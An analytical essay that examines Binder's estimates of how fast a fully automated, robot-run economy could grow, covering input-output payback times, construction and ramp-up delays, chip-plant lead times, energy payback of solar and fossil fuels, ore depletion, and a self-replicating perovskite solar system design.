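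The table leaves out electricity, which would have a much longer payback time if solar panels supplied it. The growth rate in the last row is 1.15 per year, which means doubling in just over seven months. This is higher than the 0.79 from the first part of the series. Both figures assume emergency running and the central cost estimates for robots and computing, but the later calculation leaves out equipment and buildings that exist only to serve human workers.

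The machine-tool figure fits the evidence from factories. Haas Automation takes about a week to make as many machine tools as it uses, compared with 29 days for the industry. The industry figure should be higher, since it also includes the suppliers' machine tools, and many machine-tool companies produce far fewer machines than Haas.

An industry cannot steadily grow faster than 1 divided by its payback time, and its fastest possible growth may be far slower because the payback time counts only one kind of product. If machine tools take 29 days to replace themselves and nothing else limits growth, the machine-tool industry can grow at a rate of 12.6 per year. Growth is slower once builders also have to put up halls and power companies have to add generators. The fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow is less than a tenth of the limit for machine tools.

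The payback time also depends on how finely statisticians divide the economy. If the two industries in the example were combined into one, "machines and steel", its payback time would be 0.772 years, because purchases between them would count as the industry's need for its own product. Splitting machine-making into lathes, presses and drills would give each part a shorter payback time than the whole. Narrower categories don't make an economy grow any faster, so very short payback times in a table with 400 industries are partly a result of the table's detail.

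Even so, these figures are useful for finding bottlenecks. An industry with a payback time of one year would stop the whole economy from growing faster than 1.0 a year, whatever happened elsewhere. An industry with a short payback time doesn't impose this kind of limit by itself, but it could still be part of a slow loop through several industries, such as the one between machines and steel.

### Fixed recipes and average plants

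The tables record what firms bought in 2017, and the calculation assumes that every industry keeps buying in the same proportions as it grows. Von Neumann's model allows a choice of processes for each good, but an input-output table gives only one per industry, an average of modern and old plants. Adding processes could never lower the maximum growth rate, because the economy could keep using the old ones. Using a single process per industry can therefore make the estimates too low but not too high.

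By contrast, assuming that industries can expand without any rise in costs makes the estimated growth rate too high. Mines are the clearest exception to this assumption, because miners dig the best ore first. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about 800 million more tonnes. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37 per cent copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would need 3.3 times as much.

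Needing more equipment to mine metals has little effect on growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. With emergency running, realistic increases in the equipment needed for all metals lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77, and Binder thinks even this overstates the effect. For example, manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be bulkier. Iron is the main metal in a fast-growing economy, and the quality of its ore hardly changes. Oil and gas have a larger effect. If every mining industry needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall to 0.50, mainly because of the oil and gas wells.

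Using 2017 prices matters less than one might expect, because relative prices between industries cancel. The calculation still treats all of an industry's products as interchangeable, though. The machinery industry makes both simple pumps and precise machine tools, and a dollar of one is a poor substitute for a dollar of the other. If a growing economy needed more of the products that take the most equipment to make, using the industry's average inputs would overstate the growth rate.

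The data on equipment are coarser than the data on purchases. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, so the model gives each of the 398 industries its group's average. Suppose a group contains two industries of equal size, one with $0.50 of equipment for each dollar of annual output and the other with $2.50. The model gives both $1.50. If growth depends mostly on the second industry's product, the model understates the equipment needed by up to two-fifths. This error is most likely in chip-making, because chip factories are among the most expensive plants in the world but share an average with the rest of the electronics industry in these data.

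Binder argues that coarse industry categories make growth look slower. For the US, the tables with 45 industries give a rate of 0.54 and those with 398 give 0.61, a gap he attributes to the lost detail. But the two calculations also use different sources for the capital stock and different methods for working out what it consists of, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the number of industries, or whether finer data on equipment would raise or lower the rate.

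One reader thought that chips would probably be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and new plants take a long time to start producing. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital that a growing economy needs, and that an economy with enough lead time could make up for slow plants by building more of them. He said he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. His answer applies to an economy that already has the right number of chip plants, but the reader was also concerned with how today's economy would reach that number.

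The way the paper was written is another source of error. Binder says that AI models helped with every part of the work and that he wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and most of the data, with heavy AI assistance. In May 2026, he revised the robot and computing figures, which lowered the growth rates moderately. A few small errors remain. For example, he says a server pays for itself in about a week, but a $425,000 server that replaces 130 workers at $70,000 a year each would take about 17 days. This doesn't affect the growth rates, which use the 5 cents per dollar of wages.

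The doubling times follow from the growth rates, the 10 cents for robots follows from the price and the wages, and the mean for the 16 countries is correct. Checking the growth rates would mean rebuilding the matrices from the official tables, including matching 60 types of asset to the industries that make them. Until someone else does this, the 0.61 depends on one author's calculation, although the simpler ratios of capital to output give results of the same order of magnitude.

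## Construction time and other delays

Binder's growth rates for the whole economy, such as 0.79 a year with emergency running, assume that every new machine and building starts work at once. In practice, a new plant produces nothing until builders finish the hall, connect the power and test the machines. This lag can greatly slow growth, even when finished plants are very productive. A plant that makes its own value in three months would double in about two months if new equipment started work immediately, but in seven months if the equipment had to wait a year.

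### The growth rule with a delay

Suppose again that one sector makes all its own equipment, and that each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year. With a delay of *L* years, the equipment that starts work today is what the sector made *L* years ago, when its capital stock was smaller. If the stock grows steadily at the rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*), so

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

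The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so the simplest way to solve it is by trial. With *a* = 1 and a delay of one year, guessing *g* = 0.5 makes the right-hand side 0.61, and guessing 0.6 makes it 0.55. The two sides are equal at *g* = 0.567, which gives a doubling time of 1.22 years. The next table gives doubling times in years for other cases, ignoring wear.

| New capital made per unit of capital each year (*a*) | No delay | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
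|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A plant that is ten times as productive doubles ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only 2.6 times as fast with a two-year delay. A delay matters more when growth is faster, because the economy has grown more by the time the equipment starts work. When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, the growth rate rises roughly with the logarithm of *a*, as Binder points out in the third part of his series, where he uses the same formula.

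The doubling time can still be shorter than the delay, because builders can start many plants at once. In steady growth, the ratio of goods tied up in unfinished plants to capital in use is e^(*gL*) − 1. This ratio is about three-quarters for *a* = 1 and a one-year delay, and eight for *a* = 10 and a two-year delay. In the second case, most of the economy's capital would be in unfinished plants.

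As before, wear lengthens the doubling time, from 1.22 to 1.33 years if 7 per cent of the working capital wears out each year.

### Separate delays for buildings and equipment

A lathe can start work within weeks of leaving its maker, but a factory hall takes much longer to finish. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore uses one delay for structures and another for everything else. He multiplies the capital each industry needs by a factor that grows with the delay and the growth rate, and repeats the calculation until the growth rate stops changing.

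Binder also avoids counting the construction wait twice by adding only the cost above normal interest. Official capital figures already include some of the cost of waiting, because investors pay interest while a factory is being built. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a plant. But an economy growing at 0.8 a year becomes nearly five times as large in two years, so the same wait costs it far more.

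The table below gives his growth rates for emergency running at the central cost of robots and computing, with doubling times in years in brackets.

| Delay for equipment | No delay for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.73 (0.95) | 0.68 (1.02) | 0.60 (1.16) | 0.49 (1.41) |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 (0.92) | 0.70 (0.99) | 0.66 (1.05) | 0.59 (1.17) | 0.48 (1.44) |
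| 3 months | 0.70 (0.99) | 0.66 (1.05) | 0.63 (1.10) | 0.57 (1.22) | 0.47 (1.47) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (1.08) | 0.61 (1.14) | 0.58 (1.20) | 0.54 (1.28) | 0.46 (1.51) |

Structures make up about 49 per cent of the capital in the fastest-growing mix of industries, so a delay for structures affects only about half of the capital. Even a two-year delay therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about 60 per cent, compared with 135 per cent in the single-sector case with *a* = 1. For the same reason, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time by about the same amount whether it applies to structures or to equipment.

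These delays are averages, equal to about half the time a project takes, because a builder pours the foundations in the first weeks but installs the last motors just before opening. If materials arrive evenly over a six-month project, they are in place for an average of three months before the factory opens. The two-year column in the table therefore describes buildings that take about four years to finish.

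Counting half the building time as the delay slightly understates the cost of long projects, because the materials that wait longest add disproportionately to the cost in a fast-growing economy. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, it understates the cost by about 3 per cent for a structure that takes one year to build, and by about 10 per cent for one that takes two years.

Binder's combined case includes the cost of robots and computing, and doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. It also adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

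| How plants run | Growth rate before delays | Growth rate with delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Around the clock, as in an emergency | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 168 hours a week without any stops | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

In both faster cases, delays add about two months to the doubling time. All three rows assume that people consume nothing. An average delay of six months for structures means they take a year to build, which is slower than Binder expects from robots. He thinks crews working around the clock could put up factories in three to six months, which would make the average delay two to three months.

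In the third part of his series, he replaces the two delays with separate ones for each industry. Nineteen industries, including metals, oil refining, cement and chip-making, also have a delay for bringing a finished plant into operation. Materials have delays too. An order of steel takes about three days to make, most manufactured goods take one to three weeks, and an advanced chip takes about 90 days. For an AI-run economy, he removes all regulatory delays and shortens physical work to the fastest demonstrated times. He keeps minimum times for some steps, such as the two weeks that precast concrete needs to cure.

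With these shortened delays and emergency running, the growth rate is 0.68 a year. His simpler two-delay model gives 0.63 with delays of six months for structures and five weeks for equipment. (The table in Part 1 gives 0.66 for the same delays, perhaps because he revised other figures between the two.) The additional detail makes little difference. The assumption that robots can build everywhere as fast as people have built in the best cases matters more. Three types of building (factories, offices and other commercial buildings, and other structures apart from housing) make up more than a third of the capital and account for most of the slowdown, so the result depends mainly on how quickly builders can finish them.

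### How long factories take to build

Most factories take one to two years to build. The usual example of how quickly one can be built is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days according to Binder and to Davidson and Hadshar. That number is accurate, but it doesn't cover all the work of building a working factory. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) traces it to the state news agency Xinhua, which counted 168 working days from the permits to the connection of the electricity supply. At five working days a week, this would be almost eight months. The magazine gives it as about six months, which would fit if the crews worked nearly every day.

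Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives a more useful figure of ten months for the Shanghai plant, from breaking ground in January 2019 to being ready for production in October. By then the plant was making complete cars on a trial basis, from pressing the body panels to final assembly. Tesla put its capacity at 150,000 cars a year and said it cost about 65 per cent less per unit of capacity than the Model 3 production system in the United States. Tesla expected to save about half the cost per unit of capacity on its next production line in California, partly by using what it had learned in Shanghai.

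Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which makes large grid batteries, was built at a similar speed. Construction began on 23 May 2024 and trial production on 27 December, according to CarNewsChina's *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months* (2025). Regular production began on 11 February 2025, less than nine months after construction began, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The plant cost 1.45 billion yuan (about $200 million) and can make up to 10,000 batteries a year.

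This second example is weaker evidence than the car plant. The site mostly assembles bought-in parts, including battery cells from the Chinese companies CATL and BYD, so it needs relatively little equipment of its own. Copying the whole supply chain would also mean building plants for the cells and their chemicals.

Both plants also had unusual advantages. An analyst at Morningstar told Bloomberg Businessweek that the car plant's construction was fast "even by Chinese standards". He thought that how quickly Tesla acquired the land and borrowed from state-owned banks pointed to strong government support. A fully automated economy could have similar support if its government wanted rapid growth, but Tesla also relied on existing construction firms and equipment suppliers. We can't tell from two plants whether a country could build thousands of them at this speed at the same time.

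### From opening to full output

A factory rarely reaches full output when it opens, because its operators have to adjust the machines, find faults and wait for suppliers to catch up. Tesla (2020) reported that its Shanghai plant had made just under 1,000 cars for customers within a year of groundbreaking. The plant had also reached a demonstrated rate of more than 3,000 cars a week, excluding local battery pack production, which matches its initial capacity of 150,000 a year. Tesla had struggled for months to reach 1,000 cars a week at its original plant in California.

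By October 2020, about 21 months after groundbreaking, the plant could make 5,000 cars a week, or 250,000 a year, working three shifts, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Giga Shanghai*. Construction was still not quite finished. Some of the increase probably came from added equipment and longer hours, so the whole period shouldn't be counted as time spent getting the original machines to work properly.

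If output rises steadily after opening, the ramp-up period adds about half its length to the average delay. The table compares three ways of measuring the delay for the Shanghai plant. The doubling times assume *a* = 1, no wear, and the same delay for all capital, so they are illustrations rather than estimates for the economy.

| What the delay includes | Average delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
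| 168 calendar days of building | 3 months | 10 months |
| Ten months of building and a three-month ramp to 3,000 cars a week | 6.5 months | 12 months |
| Ten months of building and a twelve-month ramp to 5,000 cars a week | 11 months | 14 months |

Without any delay, the doubling time would be 8.3 months. Counting only building construction time misses more than half of the slowdown, even for one of the fastest large factories on record. Binder's industry-by-industry model includes time for bringing plants into operation only in the nineteen industries where he expects it to matter most, and car-making is not among the examples he names.

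### Waiting lists and the time it takes to make things

A new factory also has to wait for its equipment. Binder puts delivery times at weeks for standard machinery, which would include ordinary machine tools, and at more than a year for some specialised items. Most of a long wait can be spent queuing behind other customers. Binder excludes this time and bases his delays on how long a product takes to make.

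| Product | Time to make | Wait for a customer ordering today |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machinery | Usually 1–3 weeks | Weeks |
| Large power transformer | 3 months | Several years |
| Aircraft | 9–12 months | Several years |
| Ship | 12 months | Several years |
| Machine for printing the most advanced chips | 4–5 months to assemble | 12–18 months |

The chip-printing figures come from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, which reports no single consistent source for the assembly time. Subtracting the assembly time from the total wait overestimates the queue, because part of the remaining wait is also production time. Suppliers have to grind the machine's mirrors and build its other components before anyone can assemble it. Binder's model allows for this by giving each component its own delay.

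Leaving out queues makes sense for an economy in steady growth. Every industry then expands at the same rate, so a transformer maker can predict next year's orders and build the capacity in advance. Today, a maker that doubles its capacity during a boom risks having no use for the addition afterwards, so it can be cheaper to make customers wait.

During the transition to fast growth, though, queues could last as long as suppliers react to orders instead of anticipating them. Suppose orders for transformers double every year, and makers always build enough capacity to match the previous year's orders. Production then stays a year behind orders, so each customer waits a year even though capacity also doubles every year. The wait ends only if makers build for orders they have not yet received. Better forecasting by AI could help with that, and so could buyers who pay for the new capacity.

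Queues are also likely to get worse at first. An economy switching from consumer goods to machinery would suddenly need far more transformers, cranes and machine tools than their makers can supply. Binder's figures of 0.59 and 0.95 describe growth after these shortages end.

### The objection about chip plants

Chip-making combines many of these delays. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on the most advanced chips. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts its output at about 65 machines a year. Assembling one and setting it up in a chip plant takes seven to nine months. A chip then spends about three months in production, so at least ten to twelve months pass between the start of assembly and the first finished chips, not counting the time needed to build the plant or learn to make chips with few defects.

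According to the essay, these limits would remain if AI did all the engineering and planning but there were no humanoid robots to do the physical work. Its argument therefore applies to a less automated economy than Binder's. Robots could remove some of the limits, for example by staffing more workshops for mirrors and precision parts, but polishing and testing a mirror would still take time however many workers were available.

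*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) also finds that people are the main constraint. They consider a significant expansion plausible, but estimate that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone would provide more than 10³⁶ calculations' worth of AI computing by 2034. Full automation would remove that shortage, so their estimate is little evidence of what would limit chip production afterwards.

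A reader asked Binder, who posts as djbinder, whether huge spending on chips could make up for these lead times, and Binder replied that building more plants would compensate. The rule for delays can be used to check this. Suppose that chip plants have an average delay of three years while the economy grows at 0.59 a year. For each unit of chip-making capital at work, the economy would need almost five more in unfinished plants. If chip plants made up 1 per cent of all capital without delays, they would tie up about 6 per cent with them, and growth would slow by roughly a twentieth. The 1 per cent and the three years are illustrative, but they suggest that long delays in a small industry slow growth only slightly once growth is steady.

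The same numbers also support the reader's worry about the beginning. Today's chip industry doesn't have five plants under construction for every one in operation. If the delay is three years, spending more now won't produce extra chips from new plants for about three years. The reader suggested that chips might start to limit growth at the fourth doubling rather than the first, and still thought them unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial expansion. At one doubling a year, four doublings would leave enough time to build the plants if companies began in the first year, before the shortage appeared.

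Manufacturers could probably expand production of older chips faster than that of the most advanced ones, because older chips don't need extreme ultraviolet machines. Robots could use older chips to control motors and read sensors, but operators of the data centres that run the AI would want the newest ones. The more computing it takes to replace a worker, the more a shortage of the newest chips would slow growth.

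## Power supply: the industry that takes longest to replace itself

Chip plants take a long time to build, but they are a small part of industry. Energy is harder to work around, because every mill, robot, data centre and power station construction site uses it. The *energy payback time* of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

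Like any industry, an energy supply cannot sustain a growth rate above 1 divided by its payback time. A field of such panels therefore takes about a week to double if all its output goes into making more panels. Other industries can grow faster than the energy supply only temporarily, or by using less energy per unit of output.

The share of all energy that goes into expanding the energy supply equals the growth rate times the payback time. With a payback time of one year and a growth rate of 0.5 a year, that share is half.

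### Electricity from solar panels

In the last part of his series, Binder calculates how long US electricity generation takes to replace itself, first with today's mix of fuels and then in an economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms. In both cases he assumes emergency running and leaves out equipment that serves only human workers.

| | Today's mix of fuels | All-electric, solar |
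|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Highest growth rate this allows | 12.3 a year | 0.64 a year |
| Share of electricity that goes into expanding the supply | 9% | 75% |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The jump from 30 days to 1.6 years exaggerates how much slower solar power is. An industry's self-production time counts only its own product. Much of the energy used to build a power station today comes from coal, oil and gas burned by steelworks, cement kilns and lorries, and it is counted only once those users switch to electricity. Part of the jump is real, because solar farms need more equipment per unit of electricity than today's power stations do. The fall in the whole economy's growth rate is the better comparison, because it covers all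 kinds of energy in both cases.

Published studies calculate energy payback differently, by adding up the energy in a plant's materials and dividing by its yearly output. Binder compares his figures with several of these studies and finds payback times of around a year for present-day energy sources, including large solar farms. Many of the studies count a panel's electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. If the power station turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, this makes a payback time of 2.5 years look like one year. Binder prefers to count the electricity itself, which is the right choice for an economy that no longer burns fuel. A payback time of one year only loosely matches 1.6 years, but it is still about twelve times that of machine tools.

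If energy were free, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and industries such as machine tools and steel would then be the main limit on growth.

### Why two estimates for solar look alike

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also estimates the effect of changing the energy supply. He replaces the fuel that industry burns with a third as much energy from electricity, because electric motors waste less energy. This raises demand for electricity by 42 per cent. He then assumes that a single technology supplies all the electricity, at costs projected for three different years.

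| Source of all electricity | Growth rate at 2023 costs | At 2030 costs | At 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With today's fuels, the rate in this version of the model is 0.79. At 2030 costs, the economy would double in about 18 months with solar and batteries and in 17 months with nuclear power. These figures leave out construction delays, which would slow nuclear power most because its plants are large.

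The growth rates of 0.45 here and 0.48 in the later calculation are close, but they come from models with different assumptions. The models can be compared by how long all industries together take to produce their own capital, which is 1 divided by the growth rate. Switching to solar adds 1.2 years to that time in the later model, close to the one year that solar with batteries adds in the earlier model at 2030 costs. Without storage, solar adds only 0.2 years in the earlier model. Binder describes the later model's solar simply as utility-scale panels, so either it includes storage or its panels take much more equipment to make. The later model still reaches a slightly higher growth rate because it leaves out the equipment that serves human workers.

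### Nights, clouds and winters

Even the battery case may be too optimistic. Binder notes that a real grid would mix several sources and need storage, transmission lines and backup power that he has not modelled.

His costs come from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The reference plant in NREL's *Utility-Scale PV-Plus-Battery* has 134 megawatts of panels and a battery that can supply 60 megawatts for four hours. In a sunny place, the panels would average about 21 megawatts over day and night. The battery could supply that much for about 11 hours, which is enough for most of a night but not for a cloudy week.

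The seasons are a bigger problem. A Los Angeles house with enough panels to meet its average demand would fall short by up to about 80 per cent on some January days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Batteries Need to Get Big—Like, Enormous—for Solar Power to Shine*. In a study of US electricity systems based on wind, solar power and batteries, Dowling et al. (2020) found that long-term storage, such as turning spare electricity into gas and back, lowers costs by covering gaps between seasons and between years. Binder's table includes no long-term storage. An automated industry could avoid part of the problem by moving to places where winter and summer differ less, or by stopping its furnaces on dark days, though that would slow its growth.

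### Oil, gas and poorer ores

Staying with fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, but industry burns oil, whereas it keeps most of the metal it mines. Binder estimates that about a third of all the oil ever extracted, some 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital stock now in use. Doubling that stock would take roughly another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever transport and other users burned in the meantime.

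| Fuel | Extracted so far | Left to extract | Needed to double the capital stock | To multiply it by five | To multiply it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, billion barrels | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 | more than exists |
| Natural gas, trillion cubic metres | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 | 675 |

The oil would therefore last for one doubling but probably not for a second. Extracting oil from shale rock by heating it might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but would take several times as much equipment per barrel as today. Gas would last for about three doublings. Coal would last much longer, since more than 9,600 billion tonnes remain and only about 400 billion have been extracted so far. However, Binder considers the climate damage from burning coal at that scale catastrophic.

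Extraction speed is a further constraint. At today's 100 million barrels a day, pumping the 700 billion barrels needed for one doubling would take 19 years, so a world economy that doubled in a year would need about twenty times today's oil output. This overstates the problem for an economy on the fastest growth path, because only the industries that make capital goods have to double, and they are a small part of today's economy.

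Binder's oil figures leave out oil made from coal and gas, which companies already produce commercially. At typical energy contents, the remaining gas holds about three times as much energy as the remaining oil, and the remaining coal about twenty times as much. But conversion wastes a large part of that energy, requires its own plants and adds to carbon emissions.

Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to get around resource shortages, as it has in the past. One reader replied that humans spent most of their history at the Malthusian limit, where population grows until food runs short, and would have multiplied much faster with unlimited good land. Both can be right, since farmland limited population growth for millennia and industry has escaped its shortages so far. But industry has never had to do so while doubling every year.

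In Binder's model, poorer metal ores slow growth much less than harder-to-extract oil does, because metal mining is a small industry and only part of the work depends on the ore. Mines and mills crush the rock and separate out a concentrate of standard quality. If copper ore contains half as much metal, they must crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Smelting the concentrate takes the same equipment whichever ore it came from. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed twenty times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.23.

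This reassurance holds for about three doublings. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be digging copper ore with about 0.15 per cent metal. Geologists think that below about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms grains that a mill can separate, and the energy needed to extract it jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but some metals have poorer substitutes. Mining dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, would take about seven times as much equipment per tonne in the larger economy. The alternative is ferrite magnets, which store about a tenth as much energy in the same volume. That could matter for robots, since compact motors depend on strong magnets.

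### A power system designed to copy itself

Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that a speed limit based on solar power may apply to current panels but not to the best panels that physics allows. In his last part, Binder tests this by designing a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build, with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has built the system.

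Most of the material in today's solar panels protects them during decades outdoors. Panels in an economy that doubles every few months need to last only long enough to pay for their replacements, so Binder designs every component for one year. His panel is a plastic film, weighing 100 grams per square metre, that machines roll out over the ground and pin down with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over crops. The film contains two thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly. One layer absorbs visible light and the other absorbs near-infrared.

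A square metre of this film takes 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would receive an average of 200 watts over day and night, turn 25 per cent of that into electricity and lose a fifth to dust, heat and wiring. This leaves 40 watts, so it would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

The rest of the system takes much longer. The next table gives the payback time for a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

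| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt of average supply | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The storage takes little energy to build because the batteries are mostly iron ore. They store power by turning the ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity that goes in, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium batteries, but lithium batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage. The energy figures imply that the design has enough storage for about twelve hours of average supply, so cloudy weeks and winters are a problem for it too.

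Better processes could shorten the 10.4-day payback time only to a point, because chemistry sets the minimum energy needed to make materials such as iron from ore. The best steelworks and smelters already use less than about twice the minimum for iron and aluminium. If every material in the design took only its minimum energy, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

### Adding the factories and the delays

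The calculation so far covers only the energy that goes into the power system itself. The smelters, film plants and lorries used to produce it also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that energy over their output. Binder lists 36 production steps and gives each a break-even time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. For the aluminium pot described earlier, this is 16 days.

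Let *T* be the 10.4 days and *g* the growth rate per day. To find what the factories add, Binder multiplies the days that each step contributes to *T* by its break-even time. Aluminium smelting contributes about three days, so its product is 46 after rounding, the largest of all. The sum over all steps, *B*, is 154. The growth rate then satisfies

*g* × (*T* + *Bg*) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, which means doubling every 13 days. At that rate, the factories add about eight days to the payback time.

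Finally, Binder adds delays. Most steps take hours, although a new solar field produces nothing until sunrise. He allows two to three weeks to build most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest, whose brick linings crack if heated too quickly. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated these times.

| Design | Doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the users, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
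| Beside the users, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |

When power has to travel a long distance, storage makes the system faster to copy. Without storage, the line has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. Factories also stand idle at night.

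The assumption of two or three weeks per factory affects the doubling time less than one might think. It seems the easiest assumption to challenge, since Tesla needed ten months in Shanghai. But if every plant took ten months to build and used energy evenly throughout, the same method would give a doubling time of about six weeks for the long-distance design with storage. Binder also repeats the calculation with the equipment today's industries use instead of his lighter plants. Without delays, this gives a doubling time of 32 days instead of 13.

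Several parts of the design are unproven. Laboratories have made small double-layer perovskite cells with an efficiency of 28 per cent. Binder expects 22 to 25 per cent from whole panels, and his figure of 25 per cent is the top of that range. No company makes such panels on a large scale, and their moisture barrier would need a faster coating process than flexible electronics manufacturers use today. Binder is least certain about the catalyst that helps the batteries react with oxygen, which has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency slightly, to about 50 per cent.

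Materials would also run short. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (trillions of watts) of power. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, though seawater contains iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Judging by Binder's figures, copper would run short once panels covered just over a quarter of the land, because covering all of it would take about 5.3 billion tonnes and he lists resources of 1.5 billion. He says this would happen only once panels covered most of the land. Land would run out too, since a system that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would cover all of it in four and a half months.

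The 16 days is therefore a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and only for a short time. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire. Binder thinks they could limit growth more, but finds them hard to analyse from physics alone. Even if energy were free, today's methods for making everything else would limit the growth rate to about 1.5 a year, or one doubling every five and a half months.

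## How much faster production could go if designed for speed

Binder's solar film takes little energy to make because it only has to last a year. Today's factories contain almost nothing like it. Engineers designed them for owners who paid high wages and low interest, and who needed room for people as well as machines. The maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year with emergency running therefore applies to factories copying themselves with the methods of 2017. As Binder points out, it also leaves out the savings from producing in larger volumes.

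In the third part of his series, he estimates how much faster industry could grow if it changed its methods, using only techniques that firms use now or have used before. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, at which the economy doubles in about 12 months. That rate assumes emergency running, robots and computing at their central cost, and delays shortened to the fastest demonstrated times.

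### Removing what only people need

The original calculation leaves out consumer goods but still includes what firms buy for their staff, such as lunches for miners. Binder checks whether a firm without human workers would still need the item in each row of the input-output table. He removes offices, shops, hotels and services such as payroll. He keeps warehouses and industrial plant, but takes 10 per cent off the cost of things that are more expensive because they have to accommodate people, such as lorries with cabs and process buildings with toilets and car parks.

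Some items are hard to classify. A firm run by AI would need no lawyers for employment disputes, but it would still have to audit its books and decide where to invest. Binder's split for legal, accounting and consulting services is a crude estimate, as is the 10 per cent.

Offices account for the largest savings, partly because they appear in the tables both as buildings that firms own and as rent that firms pay. Together, these cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. Binder is more confident in this change than in the other three, because a mine without workers doesn't need facilities such as a canteen. Robots would need some buildings for charging and repairs, which would offset a little of the gain.

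### Running every plant more like the best ones

Input-output tables describe the average plant, but in US manufacturing a plant at the 90th percentile gets 40 to 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant in its industry. AI might manage every plant as well as the best managers do, but part of the gap comes from pricing, location and measurement error. Binder therefore counts only the roughly one third of the gap that Bloom and colleagues (2019) attribute to management practices, research, information technology and workers' education. This gives a gain of about 12 per cent for a typical manufacturing industry, and he assumes 10 per cent in other industries.

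If the better plants only need fewer workers, growth hardly changes, because robot labour is already cheap. If they also need less equipment and material, growth rises by a larger percentage than the saving. Suppose an industry spends half its sales on materials and has equipment worth one year's sales. Ignoring wear, it can grow at 0.5 a year. Cutting both materials and equipment by 6 per cent raises this to 0.56, a gain of 13 per cent, because the industry can turn the materials it saves into new equipment.

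No study has measured how much of the gap between plants comes from saving labour alone and how much from saving all inputs. Binder assumes an even split, based on research by Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018) into how technology changes over time. The resulting gain in growth is modest.

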